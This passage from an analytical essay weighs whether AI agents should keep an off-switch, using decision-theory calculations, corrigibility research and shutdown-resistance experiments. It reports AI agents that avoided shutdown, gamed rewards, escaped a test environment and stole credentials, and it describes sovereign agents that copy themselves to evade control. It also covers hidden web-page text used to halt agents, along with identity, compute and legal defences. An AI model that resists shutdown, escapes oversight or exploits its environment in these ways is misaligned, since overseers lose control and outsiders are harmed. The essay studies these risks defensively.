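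Builders reply that the holder may use the switch for extortion or censorship. Let q be the probability that she abuses it, and suppose the result is worth −10 if she does. The agent with a switch is worth 9(1 − q) − 10q = 9 − 19q. This is more than 4, its value without a switch, only if q is below 5/19, or about 0.26. On these numbers, a developer who expects a one-in-three chance of abuse should remove the switch.

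More generally, suppose that the good outcome is worth g, the bad outcome has probability p and costs L, and abuse costs A. Keeping the switch is better when

q < pL / ((1 − p)g + A)

The top of the fraction is the expected harm that a well-used switch prevents. The bottom is the loss from abuse, including the benefits the agent would otherwise have brought. Only L changes in the table.

| Loss in the bad case | Value without a switch | Value with a switch | Keeping the switch is better if |
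|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 9 − 19q | q is below 0.03 |
| 50 | 4 | 9 − 19q | q is below 0.26 |
| 100 | −1 | 9 − 19q | q is below 0.53 |
| 200 | −11 | 9 − 19q | always |

With a possible loss of 200, even a switch that its holder is certain to abuse is better than none, since the agent is worth −10 with it and −11 without it. The developer can also decide not to release the agent, which is worth 0. In the last two rows, she should never release it without a switch, and should release it with one only if q is below 9/19, or about 0.47.

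The builders' argument is therefore strongest for agents that can do little harm. Costanza's contract limits it to four actions, which is meant to make it such an agent. The argument also depends on q, which a developer can reduce without removing the switch, for example by dividing control of the switch among several holders.

### Giving up a power to make a promise believable

The calculation counts abuse only when it happens, but the possibility of abuse can also put people off dealing with an agent. This gives the builders their best theoretical argument. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that people can gain by irreversibly giving up some of their choices. His example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and doubts that the buyer will walk away. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with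 a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would then leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot get out of it.

Schelling applies the same idea to promises. A company's "right" to be sued lets it borrow money, because lenders know that a court can make the company repay them. He also describes trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who cannot open the truck.

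A developer who destroys her keys does something similar, and attestation or a public blockchain lets others check that she has done it. Losing the switch can be worthwhile if doing so attracts enough users. In the example above, raising the value of the good outcome from 10 to 16 would make the agent without a switch worth 0.9 × 16 − 5 = 9.4, slightly more than the 9 it is worth with a switch that is used perfectly. But an agent that more people trust with more money can usually do more damage. If the bad outcome grows in proportion, from −50 to −80, the agent without a switch is worth only 6.4.

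Whether a developer has to give up the power to halt an agent depends on what she promises. As long as users can withdraw their deposits from a halted agent, she can promise not to take their money or change the rules and still keep that power.

An operator's power to halt an agent weakens her promise that it will keep acting even if she later has reason to stop it. Suppose an agent collects premiums and pays claims after floods, and its operator keeps whatever is left. She could halt it just as the claims arrive and keep the premiums. Someone who arranges for an agent to carry out her will may similarly worry that her heirs will stop it, and a publisher who uses one to release banned documents may worry that the government will.

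Even these promises don't always require an agent that nobody can stop. The truck driver cannot open the lock, but someone at the depot presumably can. Schelling also notes that the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. So the insurance agent's customers could hold the power to halt it without making the operator's promise less believable. This works less well against censorship, because a government may be able to pressure anyone it can find who holds that power.

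Commitment also makes threats more believable. If an agent will publish stolen medical records unless the victim pays, and the thief cannot call it off, arresting him does not remove the threat. Schelling also warns that two parties can reach a stalemate by committing themselves to incompatible positions. Parties who discover such a mistake usually want to undo it, but they could not if each had handed its position to an agent nobody can stop.

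An agent can also make commitments while someone keeps an off-switch. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a goal for robots that would lead them to make binding commitments about their future behaviour, because people can plan better if they know how a robot will react. Those commitments limit what the robot does, as Costanza's list of actions does, but they don't require the robot to be unstoppable.

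### Holders who make mistakes or know less

In practice, the person holding the switch will sometimes be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off-switch. They model an imperfect human who errs more often when less is at stake. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision if it is unsure what she wants, and less if she often errs.

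A developer can tolerate a holder who often stops good agents by mistake. Suppose the holder always stops the bad agent in the example but also stops the good one with probability e. The agent is then worth 9(1 − e), which is more than 4 unless she wrongly stops over 55% of good agents.

If the robot is certain of U, any chance that the human will decide wrongly gives it a reason to bypass her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Overconfidence can mislead a developer in the same way. If she puts the chance of the bad outcome at 1% when it is 10%, she will remove the switch whenever q is above about 0.025, although the correct threshold is 0.26.

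Neth points out that the agent may also misunderstand the human's answer. In the second hotel example, asking gains only 0.5, so booking at once becomes better if the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. A switch that cuts the power avoids this problem because it works even if the agent misunderstands the human.

The human may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a woman who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the deletion program suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

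| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on the old system, where running the program is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth 2. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. But the assistant could run the old program without asking and ask only about the new one. Running the old program loses 1 at worst. The four results are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. So an agent with good intentions can sometimes do better by acting without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

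Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely make the decision alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can even make the agent defer to her less. The proof assumes that both parties want the same outcome, so it does not show that a trading agent should be free of its operator's control just because it sees far more of the market than she does. The operator may also know things that the agent does not, such as that people are feeding it false messages, as happened in Spore.fun.

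*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, so an agent can learn to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is low. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also gives the human and the agent private information. Both let an agent ask less often while a person can still override it, which addresses the complaint that oversight is slow.

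### When the agent's goals may be wrong

The off-switch game assumes an agent that pursues the human's interests but is unsure what they are. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such an agent is a difficult unsolved problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from the opposite assumption, that programmers will probably get a complex goal wrong on the first try. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or shut it down. The agent must also not deceive them, should repair or report broken safety measures, and may create only corrigible agents.

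Soares and colleagues worry that an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. Uncertainty does not always remove that reason. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It has reason to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

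*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error makes the agent treat the loss as a large gain. So in 5% of cases it causes the loss whatever the human tells it. That is an average loss of 2.5, enough to make the game's expected value negative. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty agent ignores it. If the programmers instead hard-wire the agent to obey that instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. The expected value is then 0.9. Carey writes that a shutdown button is for use "in the event that all other assurances failed", so it should not depend on those assurances.

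The hard-wired switch fails if the agent can find a way around it. Soares and colleagues show why rewarding the agent for shutting down may not solve this problem. Too small a reward leaves it with a reason to prevent shutdown, while too large a reward gives it a reason to misbehave so that people will switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for such a switch in every setting.

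In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want can do better than one that obeys every order. But if its model of what they want leaves out something they care about, the robot disobeys more often than it should. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience until such models improve.

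Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that expecting agents to resist shutdown even when they are about to cause a catastrophe requires much stronger assumptions than supporters of that view have defended. An agent that cares at all about human wishes should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that something is wrong.

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced those rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. In a separate test on three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how the models should shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that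 such results are weak evidence about situations where serious harm is at stake.

If he is right, an off-switch is easier to use than many safety researchers fear, and so more worth keeping. A cooperative model does not make up for a missing switch. If Costanza's model complied with a plea to stop by taking no action, the contract would still pay someone to run it again the next day.

Thorstad also argues that training agents to accept shutdown can make them less useful. One method trains them to have no preference about how long they run. In a simple game where pressing a button adds three steps, an ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, while an agent trained this way presses it only about half the time. An external switch avoids this problem, but only if the agent cannot disable or evade the switch.

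### Harm to outsiders, late detection and irreversible choices

In the off-switch game, U is the value to the human who holds the switch, but a real agent can also harm strangers. Suppose the developer and her users would bear only 5 of the possible loss of 50. If she counts only their share, she will use the first row of the table and remove the switch when q is above 0.03. If she counted everyone's losses, she would keep the switch until q reached 0.26. An operator who keeps a switch may also be slow to use it on an agent that makes money for her by harming other people.

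The game also lets the human decide before the agent acts. Nobody can approve every step of an agent that acts thousands of times a day, so in practice she stops it after something has gone wrong. If she notices after half of the 50 has been lost, the agent is worth 9 − 0.1 × 25 = 6.5, and the switch is worth keeping only if q is below about 0.15. If the whole loss comes from one irreversible payment, stopping the agent afterwards only prevents the next one. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore requires that the agent obey, that it keep people informed enough to know when to stop it, and that stopping it not itself cause harm.

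The developer can remove a switch later, but she usually can't restore one she has given up. The calculation above leaves this out because it allows her only one decision, at launch. Suppose the chance of abuse over the agent's whole life is 0.3, which favours removing the switch. If she keeps it only for a trial period, the chance of abuse might be 0.05. If the trial reliably shows whether the agent is good or bad before it does serious harm, the agent is worth 9 − 19 × 0.05 = 8.05, about twice what it is worth if she removes the switch at launch. However, no trial can reveal a danger that arises later, such as the weakness in Tornado Cash's cryptography that came to light six years after its developers gave up control.

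## Warnings about unstoppable agents, and defences from outside

When a developer gives up the off-switch for an agent, the strangers it could harm have no say in the decision. In 2026, a group of cryptocurrency researchers, a team of AI security researchers, a Washington think tank and a former White House adviser each published an analysis warning about this danger. They define it differently and disagree about how near it is.

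### Four definitions of the danger

In their survey, Allen and colleagues use the broadest definition, which covers escaped agents as well as released ones, whatever their goal. Most of the team belongs to IC3, a research initiative on cryptocurrencies and smart contracts. They conclude that AI and crypto have barely begun to combine, and they call for research into which threats are realistic and which countermeasures would work. They also recommend securing the whole system around a model, because training the model to behave will not be enough once agents control infrastructure.

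Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time oversight. It obtains enough money and computing power to run without a sponsor. It can move or copy itself between hosts, so no single party can easily shut it down. It changes its tactics and tools as circumstances change. Their four levels add these properties step by step. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but stops if its host shuts it down. At Level 3 it can start new copies faster than people remove them, and at Level 4 it can also revise its own code, for example after a platform bans its accounts. To simplify the analysis, they assume that the developer sets the agent's goal and the agent never changes it, but they do not recommend this as a design.

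*Sovereign Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, includes agents that change their own goals. It has the same title as Hu and Rong's paper. According to a summary in *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, the report describes two kinds of agent that run outside human control. A "persistent" agent pursues a fixed goal that it can complete, while a "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. A sovereign agent must at least be able to keep itself hosted and revise its own directives. It is more dangerous if it can also acquire resources, multiply, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown or improve itself. Costanza, the charity agent, fits neither category neatly, since its purpose is fixed but has no end point.

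Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, adopts the four properties set out by Qu and colleagues. He makes the boldest forecast, that today's best models may already have the necessary abilities. He expects such agents to work in swarms spread over dozens of cloud companies, which would make them very hard to dismantle. Any long-term goal would give an agent a reason to protect its money and computing, even if it were not conscious.

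### Rogue agents that OpenAI could still switch off

The best-known incident behind these warnings took place in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test environment exploited flaws in it, reached the internet and broke into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face. No human had approved this or knew about it. According to Hermes, the agents stole passwords and access keys.

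ABI Research's *License to Kill* traces the breach to agents that had been communicating and working together since May. OpenAI had given them some impossible tasks and rewarded them for completing tasks but not for reporting that they couldn't. This encourages agents to look for ways around the rules, such as acquiring an administrator's privileges. ABI Research also faults OpenAI for letting training continue after revoking the agents' privileges and patching the flaws.

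These agents were rogue but not unstoppable, because they still ran on OpenAI's own computers. Ball points out that they did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers, as agents trying to survive a shutdown would have. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time, had it known what they were doing. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, blames deep flaws in both the AI companies' security and the regulation of AI.

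Costanza is almost the reverse case, since it is very hard to stop but can do only four things. The four analyses mainly concern an agent that would combine Costanza's persistence with the hacking skill of OpenAI's agents, and nobody has yet demonstrated such an agent.

| Ability | What agents have done | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against their operator's wishes | OpenAI's agents broke into another company | Copying their own weights out and running them elsewhere |
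| Running without an operator | Costanza hires strangers to run its model | Doing so with the power to message or pay anyone |
| Earning money | One agent made about $200 in a week from 2,000 blog posts | Covering all costs for months without a sponsor |
| Multiplying | Spore.fun's agents produced thirteen descendants on one company's servers | Spreading across many hosts faster than people can remove the copies |
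| Adapting | An Automaton can rewrite its own code | Doing so repeatedly without breaking what already worked |

Evidence on whether agents can earn money has changed quickly. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues cited the Remote Labor Index as a reason to doubt that they could. The index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, and the best agent had succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest public model had reached 41.3%. To make a profit, an agent must also find clients and pay for its failed attempts. An agent that used Claude to earn money would still depend on Anthropic.

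Theft may be an easier source of income for an agent than freelance work. Allen and colleagues report that, in tests on a set of smart contracts, AI agents designed attacks that would have stolen more than $4.6 million. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent with an innocent purpose could drift into crime by repeatedly adjusting its methods to raise its income. Training a model to respect the law makes this less likely, but they do not expect the training to hold in every case over a long period.

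### How a harmless agent could set a dangerous precedent

Someone who accepts that Costanza is safe can still object to its release because of what other people may do next. For one thing, they could reuse its parts. Costanza's auction, its rising bond and its check that the approved program ran do not depend on the list of four actions, so a developer could keep all three and replace the list to build an agent that could pay and message anyone. Enclaves, smart contracts and open-weight models were already public, but Andrew Russell needed months to make them work together, and the next developer can start from his design. This part of the objection weakens as AI gets better at writing software, because copying would then save less time.

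Harmless agents may also make it seem normal to release agents that no one can stop. If several run for years without an accident, people may take this as evidence that agents without an off-switch are safe, though it would be evidence only about agents with very limited powers. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents as open-ended experiments, as others once did with Bitcoin.

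Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe because it is only mathematics. He does not name them, so we have only his account of what they said they would do. But a harmless precedent would make such a release easier to defend, and anyone who believes that software cannot be dangerous has no reason to limit it to four actions.

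Finally, Costanza's donors chose to trust an agent that nobody controls, but the victims of a more powerful successor would not have consented to the risk. That risk also depends on the least careful developer. Suppose twenty developers each consider releasing a type of agent that is in fact harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It is worse than usual here because a developer who discovers her mistake cannot recall the agent.

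Russell can answer that he built Costanza partly as a warning, and that security researchers publish flaws so that people will fix them. This is a good reason to publish the design and invite attacks, but a weaker reason to leave out an off-switch. A developer could keep a key for emergencies and still show that outsiders fail to stop the agent, or run the demonstration on a test network with worthless coins.

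### The argument against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli make a more general case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They rank systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which of the program's functions to run. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, beyond any limits people set in advance.

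"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risk to people rises with each level of autonomy, because people hand over more of the decisions. An error in a model's text may mislead one reader, but the same error in an agent with access to a bank account can lose money before anyone reads it. The paper sees no clear benefit that only full autonomy can provide. It cites a 1980 incident in which American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

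This argument is about autonomy, so it doesn't count heavily against Costanza, whose model only chooses among functions that Russell wrote. It counts more against OpenClaw, which can run code on its user's computer, even though Summer Yue was able to stop hers. It applies most strongly to an agent that can run code and that nobody can stop, because people have more reason to restrict an agent's decisions if they cannot correct them afterwards. The claim about benefits is harder to establish, because a business may value an agent for solving problems that its developer did not foresee.

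### Are unstoppable agents inevitable?

Ball responds to calls for prevention mainly by arguing that such agents are coming anyway. He thinks nobody could ever have prevented this and no regulation will. Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by answering possible obstacles one at a time. They argue that legal penalties will not deter anonymous or malicious developers, and that an agent refused by one cloud company can use another in a different country. Most agents may lose money, they say, but an agent needs only one narrow line of work that pays, and only some of the time.

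These answers make it likely that somebody will release an unstoppable agent with wide powers, but they do not show how many such agents there will be. Qu and colleagues concede that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", and Ball thinks there could be anything from a handful of agents to an enormous population, depending partly on how humans respond. The number matters greatly to potential victims, so even if some releases are inevitable, that is not a reason to stop guarding against them. Nor does it excuse anyone who releases such an agent.

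Delaying powerful unstoppable agents would be useful even if their arrival were certain. Ball's preferred defence is a system for identifying agents. He writes that people are nowhere near building it, and each year of delay gives them more time to work on it. A developer who says that someone else would have released her agent anyway also has to show that her own release did not make the danger arrive sooner. One reader of Ball's essay complained that people at AI companies call the outcome inevitable while building it themselves.

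Security specialists dispute the fatalism for another reason. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports their view that familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control the risks from language models. If they are right, an agent that nobody can stop may still fail to break into well-protected systems. But OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment at a leading AI company, so access to such measures clearly doesn't guarantee that a company will apply them well.

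Ball also suggests that the public may need more open-weight models to defend itself. Defenders do need strong models to find and repair flaws, but the evidence is mixed on whether better models help defenders or attackers more. Allen and colleagues compare two tests of AI on computer security, and models repaired flaws more often than they exploited them in one test but did the opposite in the other. Open weights also give an agent a model that no company can take away. Ball's argument supports publishing models, but it doesn't justify releasing unstoppable agents, because defenders can study those in an isolated network.

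His last reply is that if no business may deal with self-sovereign agents, even a harmless one can support itself only through crime, much as the war on drugs pushed an existing trade into the hands of criminals. This is a strong argument against banning such agents from the lawful economy once they exist, but a much weaker one against banning their release, because an agent that a law-abiding developer never releases cannot turn to crime. A government could forbid release and still let businesses trade with the agents that appear anyway.

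### Identities and blacklists

People who cannot switch an agent off can still refuse to deal with it. Ball wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, much as an American has one Social Security number for life. An agent that works for somebody would have to identify that person, who could then be held responsible for its conduct. An agent that belongs to nobody would get its own identifier. Businesses could trade with it while it obeyed the law and blacklist it if it did not, which would give it a reason to behave lawfully.

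People could still speak anonymously online under this scheme, but nobody could anonymously rent large amounts of computing or order synthetic DNA. By default, agents without a responsible human could not buy houses or operate bulldozers.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* describes an earlier proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents IDs before deployment, and Singapore AISI lists traceable identity as one of ten principles. The difficulty is deciding what the identifier should belong to. Ball considers attaching it to the model, so that enough crimes by agents running on one model would lead businesses to blacklist every ownerless agent that uses it. He thinks the threat of a blacklist would give AI systems, which increasingly do the research at AI companies, a reason to make their successors behave well. But a blacklist would also punish harmless agents, and a saboteur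 could get a rival's model blacklisted by using it to commit crimes.

An identifier for each agent is fairer but easier to escape. A blacklist works only if a new identity costs more than the agent can gain before businesses list the old one. Suppose an identity costs $10 and a fraud brings in $500 before anyone notices. The agent gains $490, buys another identity and starts again. If it instead had to put down a $1,000 deposit and lost it when caught, it would lose $500 overall from the same fraud. But a deposit that high would also keep out honest agents that have just started to earn.

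Many agents will not identify themselves. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, notes that some agents work through a customer's ordinary browser, where a service may be unable to tell who is clicking. He recommends checking an agent's signature and its user's permission when the agent provides them, and limiting important actions no matter who requests them. A bank might cap a payment, ask the customer to confirm it, send a receipt and leave time to cancel. These limits work against an unstoppable agent because they restrict what the bank does and need no cooperation from the agent. However, they also slow human customers and don't affect payments the agent makes directly on a blockchain.

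### Cutting off money and computing

Qu and colleagues suggest enforcing legal obligations against an agent's assets, since a court cannot imprison a program but may be able to have its funds frozen. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, as they did with Tornado Cash. An agent can protect itself by holding ether or another currency that has no issuer, though this makes its income less stable. It can also pay for its servers in advance, so that a freeze will not stop it until the prepaid time runs out. If the agent manages other people's deposits, freezing its wallet also freezes their money.

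Limits on computing could do more, because every copy of an agent needs a machine. Ordinary malware can copy itself for almost nothing, but a large language model is expensive to run, and Ball considers this expense the only natural limit on how far agents can spread. Qu and colleagues propose that cloud companies look for unusual patterns of automated buying and make purchases harder for customers who cannot show that they are human. Such checks are weak by themselves, because an agent can hire a person to pass them. Platforms such as RentaHuman already let agents pay people for tasks in the physical world.

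Such measures can keep an agent that copies itself from spreading without limit, even if they are imperfect. Suppose, for illustration, that each running copy starts an average of 0.10 new copies a day and defenders shut down 8% of all copies a day. The population grows by 2% a day and doubles in about five weeks. If checks on customers then block 40% of new copies, each running copy starts only 0.06 a day, so the population shrinks by 2% a day and halves in about five weeks.

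The checks would have to cover more than the big cloud companies, because an agent can also rent computing from networks of independent owners. Allen and colleagues note that one such network, Akash, reported average savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud service, so an agent that Amazon refused might pay less there. These networks are less suitable for a large model that must be split across several machines, because the machines communicate over the public internet. Limits on computing are least effective against small models, which run on ordinary computers, and against an agent like Costanza that needs a machine only once a day.

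An agent that relies on smart contracts has another weak point, because those contracts get information about the outside world from oracles. Allen and colleagues consider having oracles refuse requests that look dangerous. This would require knowing what each request is for. A request to check whether a news article mentions a red balloon looks innocent, but the contract that sends it may use the answer to release payment for a crime. Reading the contract's code could reveal this. An oracle would still refuse some harmless requests and answer some dangerous ones, and someone could set up a rival that answers every request.

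### Halting an agent through what it reads

Language-model agents act on text from web pages and messages, so outsiders can try to stop an agent by placing text where it will read it. Sechan Lee and Sangdon Park tested this in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent* (2025). They hid text in web pages so that human visitors would not see it but an agent reading the page's code would. The text was meant to trigger the model's safety training and make it abandon the task. In tests with agents that were collecting personal data, writing divisive posts or attacking websites, the text stopped them more than 80% of the time.

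The method needs no access to the agent's server or keys. But it works only if the model has safety training to trigger, and a developer who uses an open-weight model can remove that training or filter out the text. A website that stops an agent protects only itself, since the agent may go on to the next site. Websites could also use the method to stop lawful agents. A shop, for example, might stop customers' assistants from comparing prices.

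### Preparing before an agent gets loose

All of these defences work better if companies act together, because an agent can look for the one host or exchange that does not take part. Hayum and colleagues want a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, according to Hermes. Microsoft and other companies formed that group in 2009 to fight a computer worm. Infected machines looked for instructions at a constantly changing list of web addresses. The group worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's makers could use them.

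That left the worm on millions of machines but kept its makers from directing it. The same tactic would achieve less against a sovereign agent, which needs no instructions from its makers. The group is a better model for cooperation between companies than for the technical means of stopping an agent.

Hayum and colleagues also want AI companies to test their models for the abilities that would let an agent become sovereign, and to develop shutdown methods on networks with no connection to the internet. They ask lawmakers to require companies to report incidents, and to hold anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm it does. Members of Congress had already announced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

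## Laws that require a way to stop AI, and who answers when there is none

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to keep an off-switch. The European Union already has two laws that require one in certain systems, but it has delayed one requirement and may repeal the other. All three measures fit systems that a company still controls much better than systems whose developer gave up control before anyone asked her to use that control.

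### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, including its affiliates' income. Anyone who operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

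The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), also lists throttling (slowing a system). The bill would only require the department to consider mandating that, along with milder steps such as disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version.

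Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". One kind occurs when a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Others are interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. After any of these, the department could order the company to use its shutdown powers in proportion to the danger. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

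Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but the posted draft is dated 13 July, before the breach became public, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The bill may not cover that break-in. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). OpenAI's agents started inside a test and used an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion ended once the agents reached the internet, but the bill might still not apply because the model was unreleased.

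In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before 3 January, when the new Congress convenes and unfinished bills lapse. He will hold the fourth-ranking Democratic post in the House in the new Congress. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu also plans a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure, which would set minimum standards and let states set stricter ones.

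### European and British rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them and bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

That duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley, a law firm. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex. The rules for other high-risk systems will follow in 2028, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

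Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is the final form of the rule that blockchain companies protested in their 2023 open letter. It covers only smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that it binds vendors of applications that use such contracts and people whose business involves deploying them for others. They must control access to the contract, keep records of its transactions and code, and provide a way to terminate or interrupt it safely.

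The European Commission has proposed deleting the article. Its reasons include unclear terms, the lack of agreed technical standards, and a stop requirement "potentially incompatible with decentralised or public blockchain architectures". A policy paper from the business school Frankfurt School (2026) supports deletion, calling the rule impracticable. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), by Brando Benifei, would keep the article. Benifei accepts that lawmakers should address the legal uncertainty and the burden on businesses, but argues that contracts which share data automatically still need minimum safeguards, including a way for somebody to control them.

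National governments, which negotiate through the Council, have leaned towards deletion. The Council of the EU's compromise text of 29 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), repeats the Commission's reasons almost word for word. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, and any line can change before the two sides agree (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Article 36 remains law until they do.

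Britain has so far proposed only a principle. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

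### A hobbyist who destroys the keys

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model and runs it in an enclave on machines she rents through a decentralised network. She gives the agent some cryptocurrency and a social media account, then destroys every key that would let her change or stop it. She does this for fun and earns nothing from it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Why it probably does not bind her |
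|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | She has no revenue from the agent |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Posting and trading are not high-risk uses |
| Data Act, Article 36 | In force, deletion proposed | The agent carries out no data-sharing agreement |
| British proposal | Political call | It creates no legal duty |

The answer would change if her agent screened job applicants for European employers. Article 14 would then apply from December 2027, even if she gave the software away under an open licence. Destroying the keys could put her in breach if it left the employers with no way to halt the system. The employers could still stop sending the agent applications, which would protect applicants from its decisions even if it kept running.

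The company that trained the model might come under the American bill if it also sells access to the model. It could shut down its own service but not the hobbyist's copy. The bill requires a company to be able to shut down its "technology", and on a strict reading no company could do that after publishing a model's weights. Rep. Ted Lieu seems to have been thinking of models that companies keep on their own servers. His office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes him on the danger from "advanced closed-weight models". The department would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the bill's definitions, so it could change which companies the rule covers.

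Many open-weight models would fall below the cost threshold anyway. Hermes 4 70B, which runs the charity agent Costanza, builds on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Meta reports that training the Llama model took about 7 million hours of chip time, which would cost $21 million at $3 an hour.

The owner of the machine hosting the hobbyist's agent could switch it off, but none of the four rules requires that. If the agent can move, each new host would have to switch it off too. The hobbyist could easily have complied with a stop requirement until she destroyed the keys. A law meant to prevent such releases would therefore have to bind people like her before launch, or require hosts to act afterwards.

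### Four reasons the law may fail

Hu and Rong give four reasons why ordinary law falls short against decentralised agents. The reasons, which they first gave with a co-author named Tay, concern territory, technology, enforcement and accountability.

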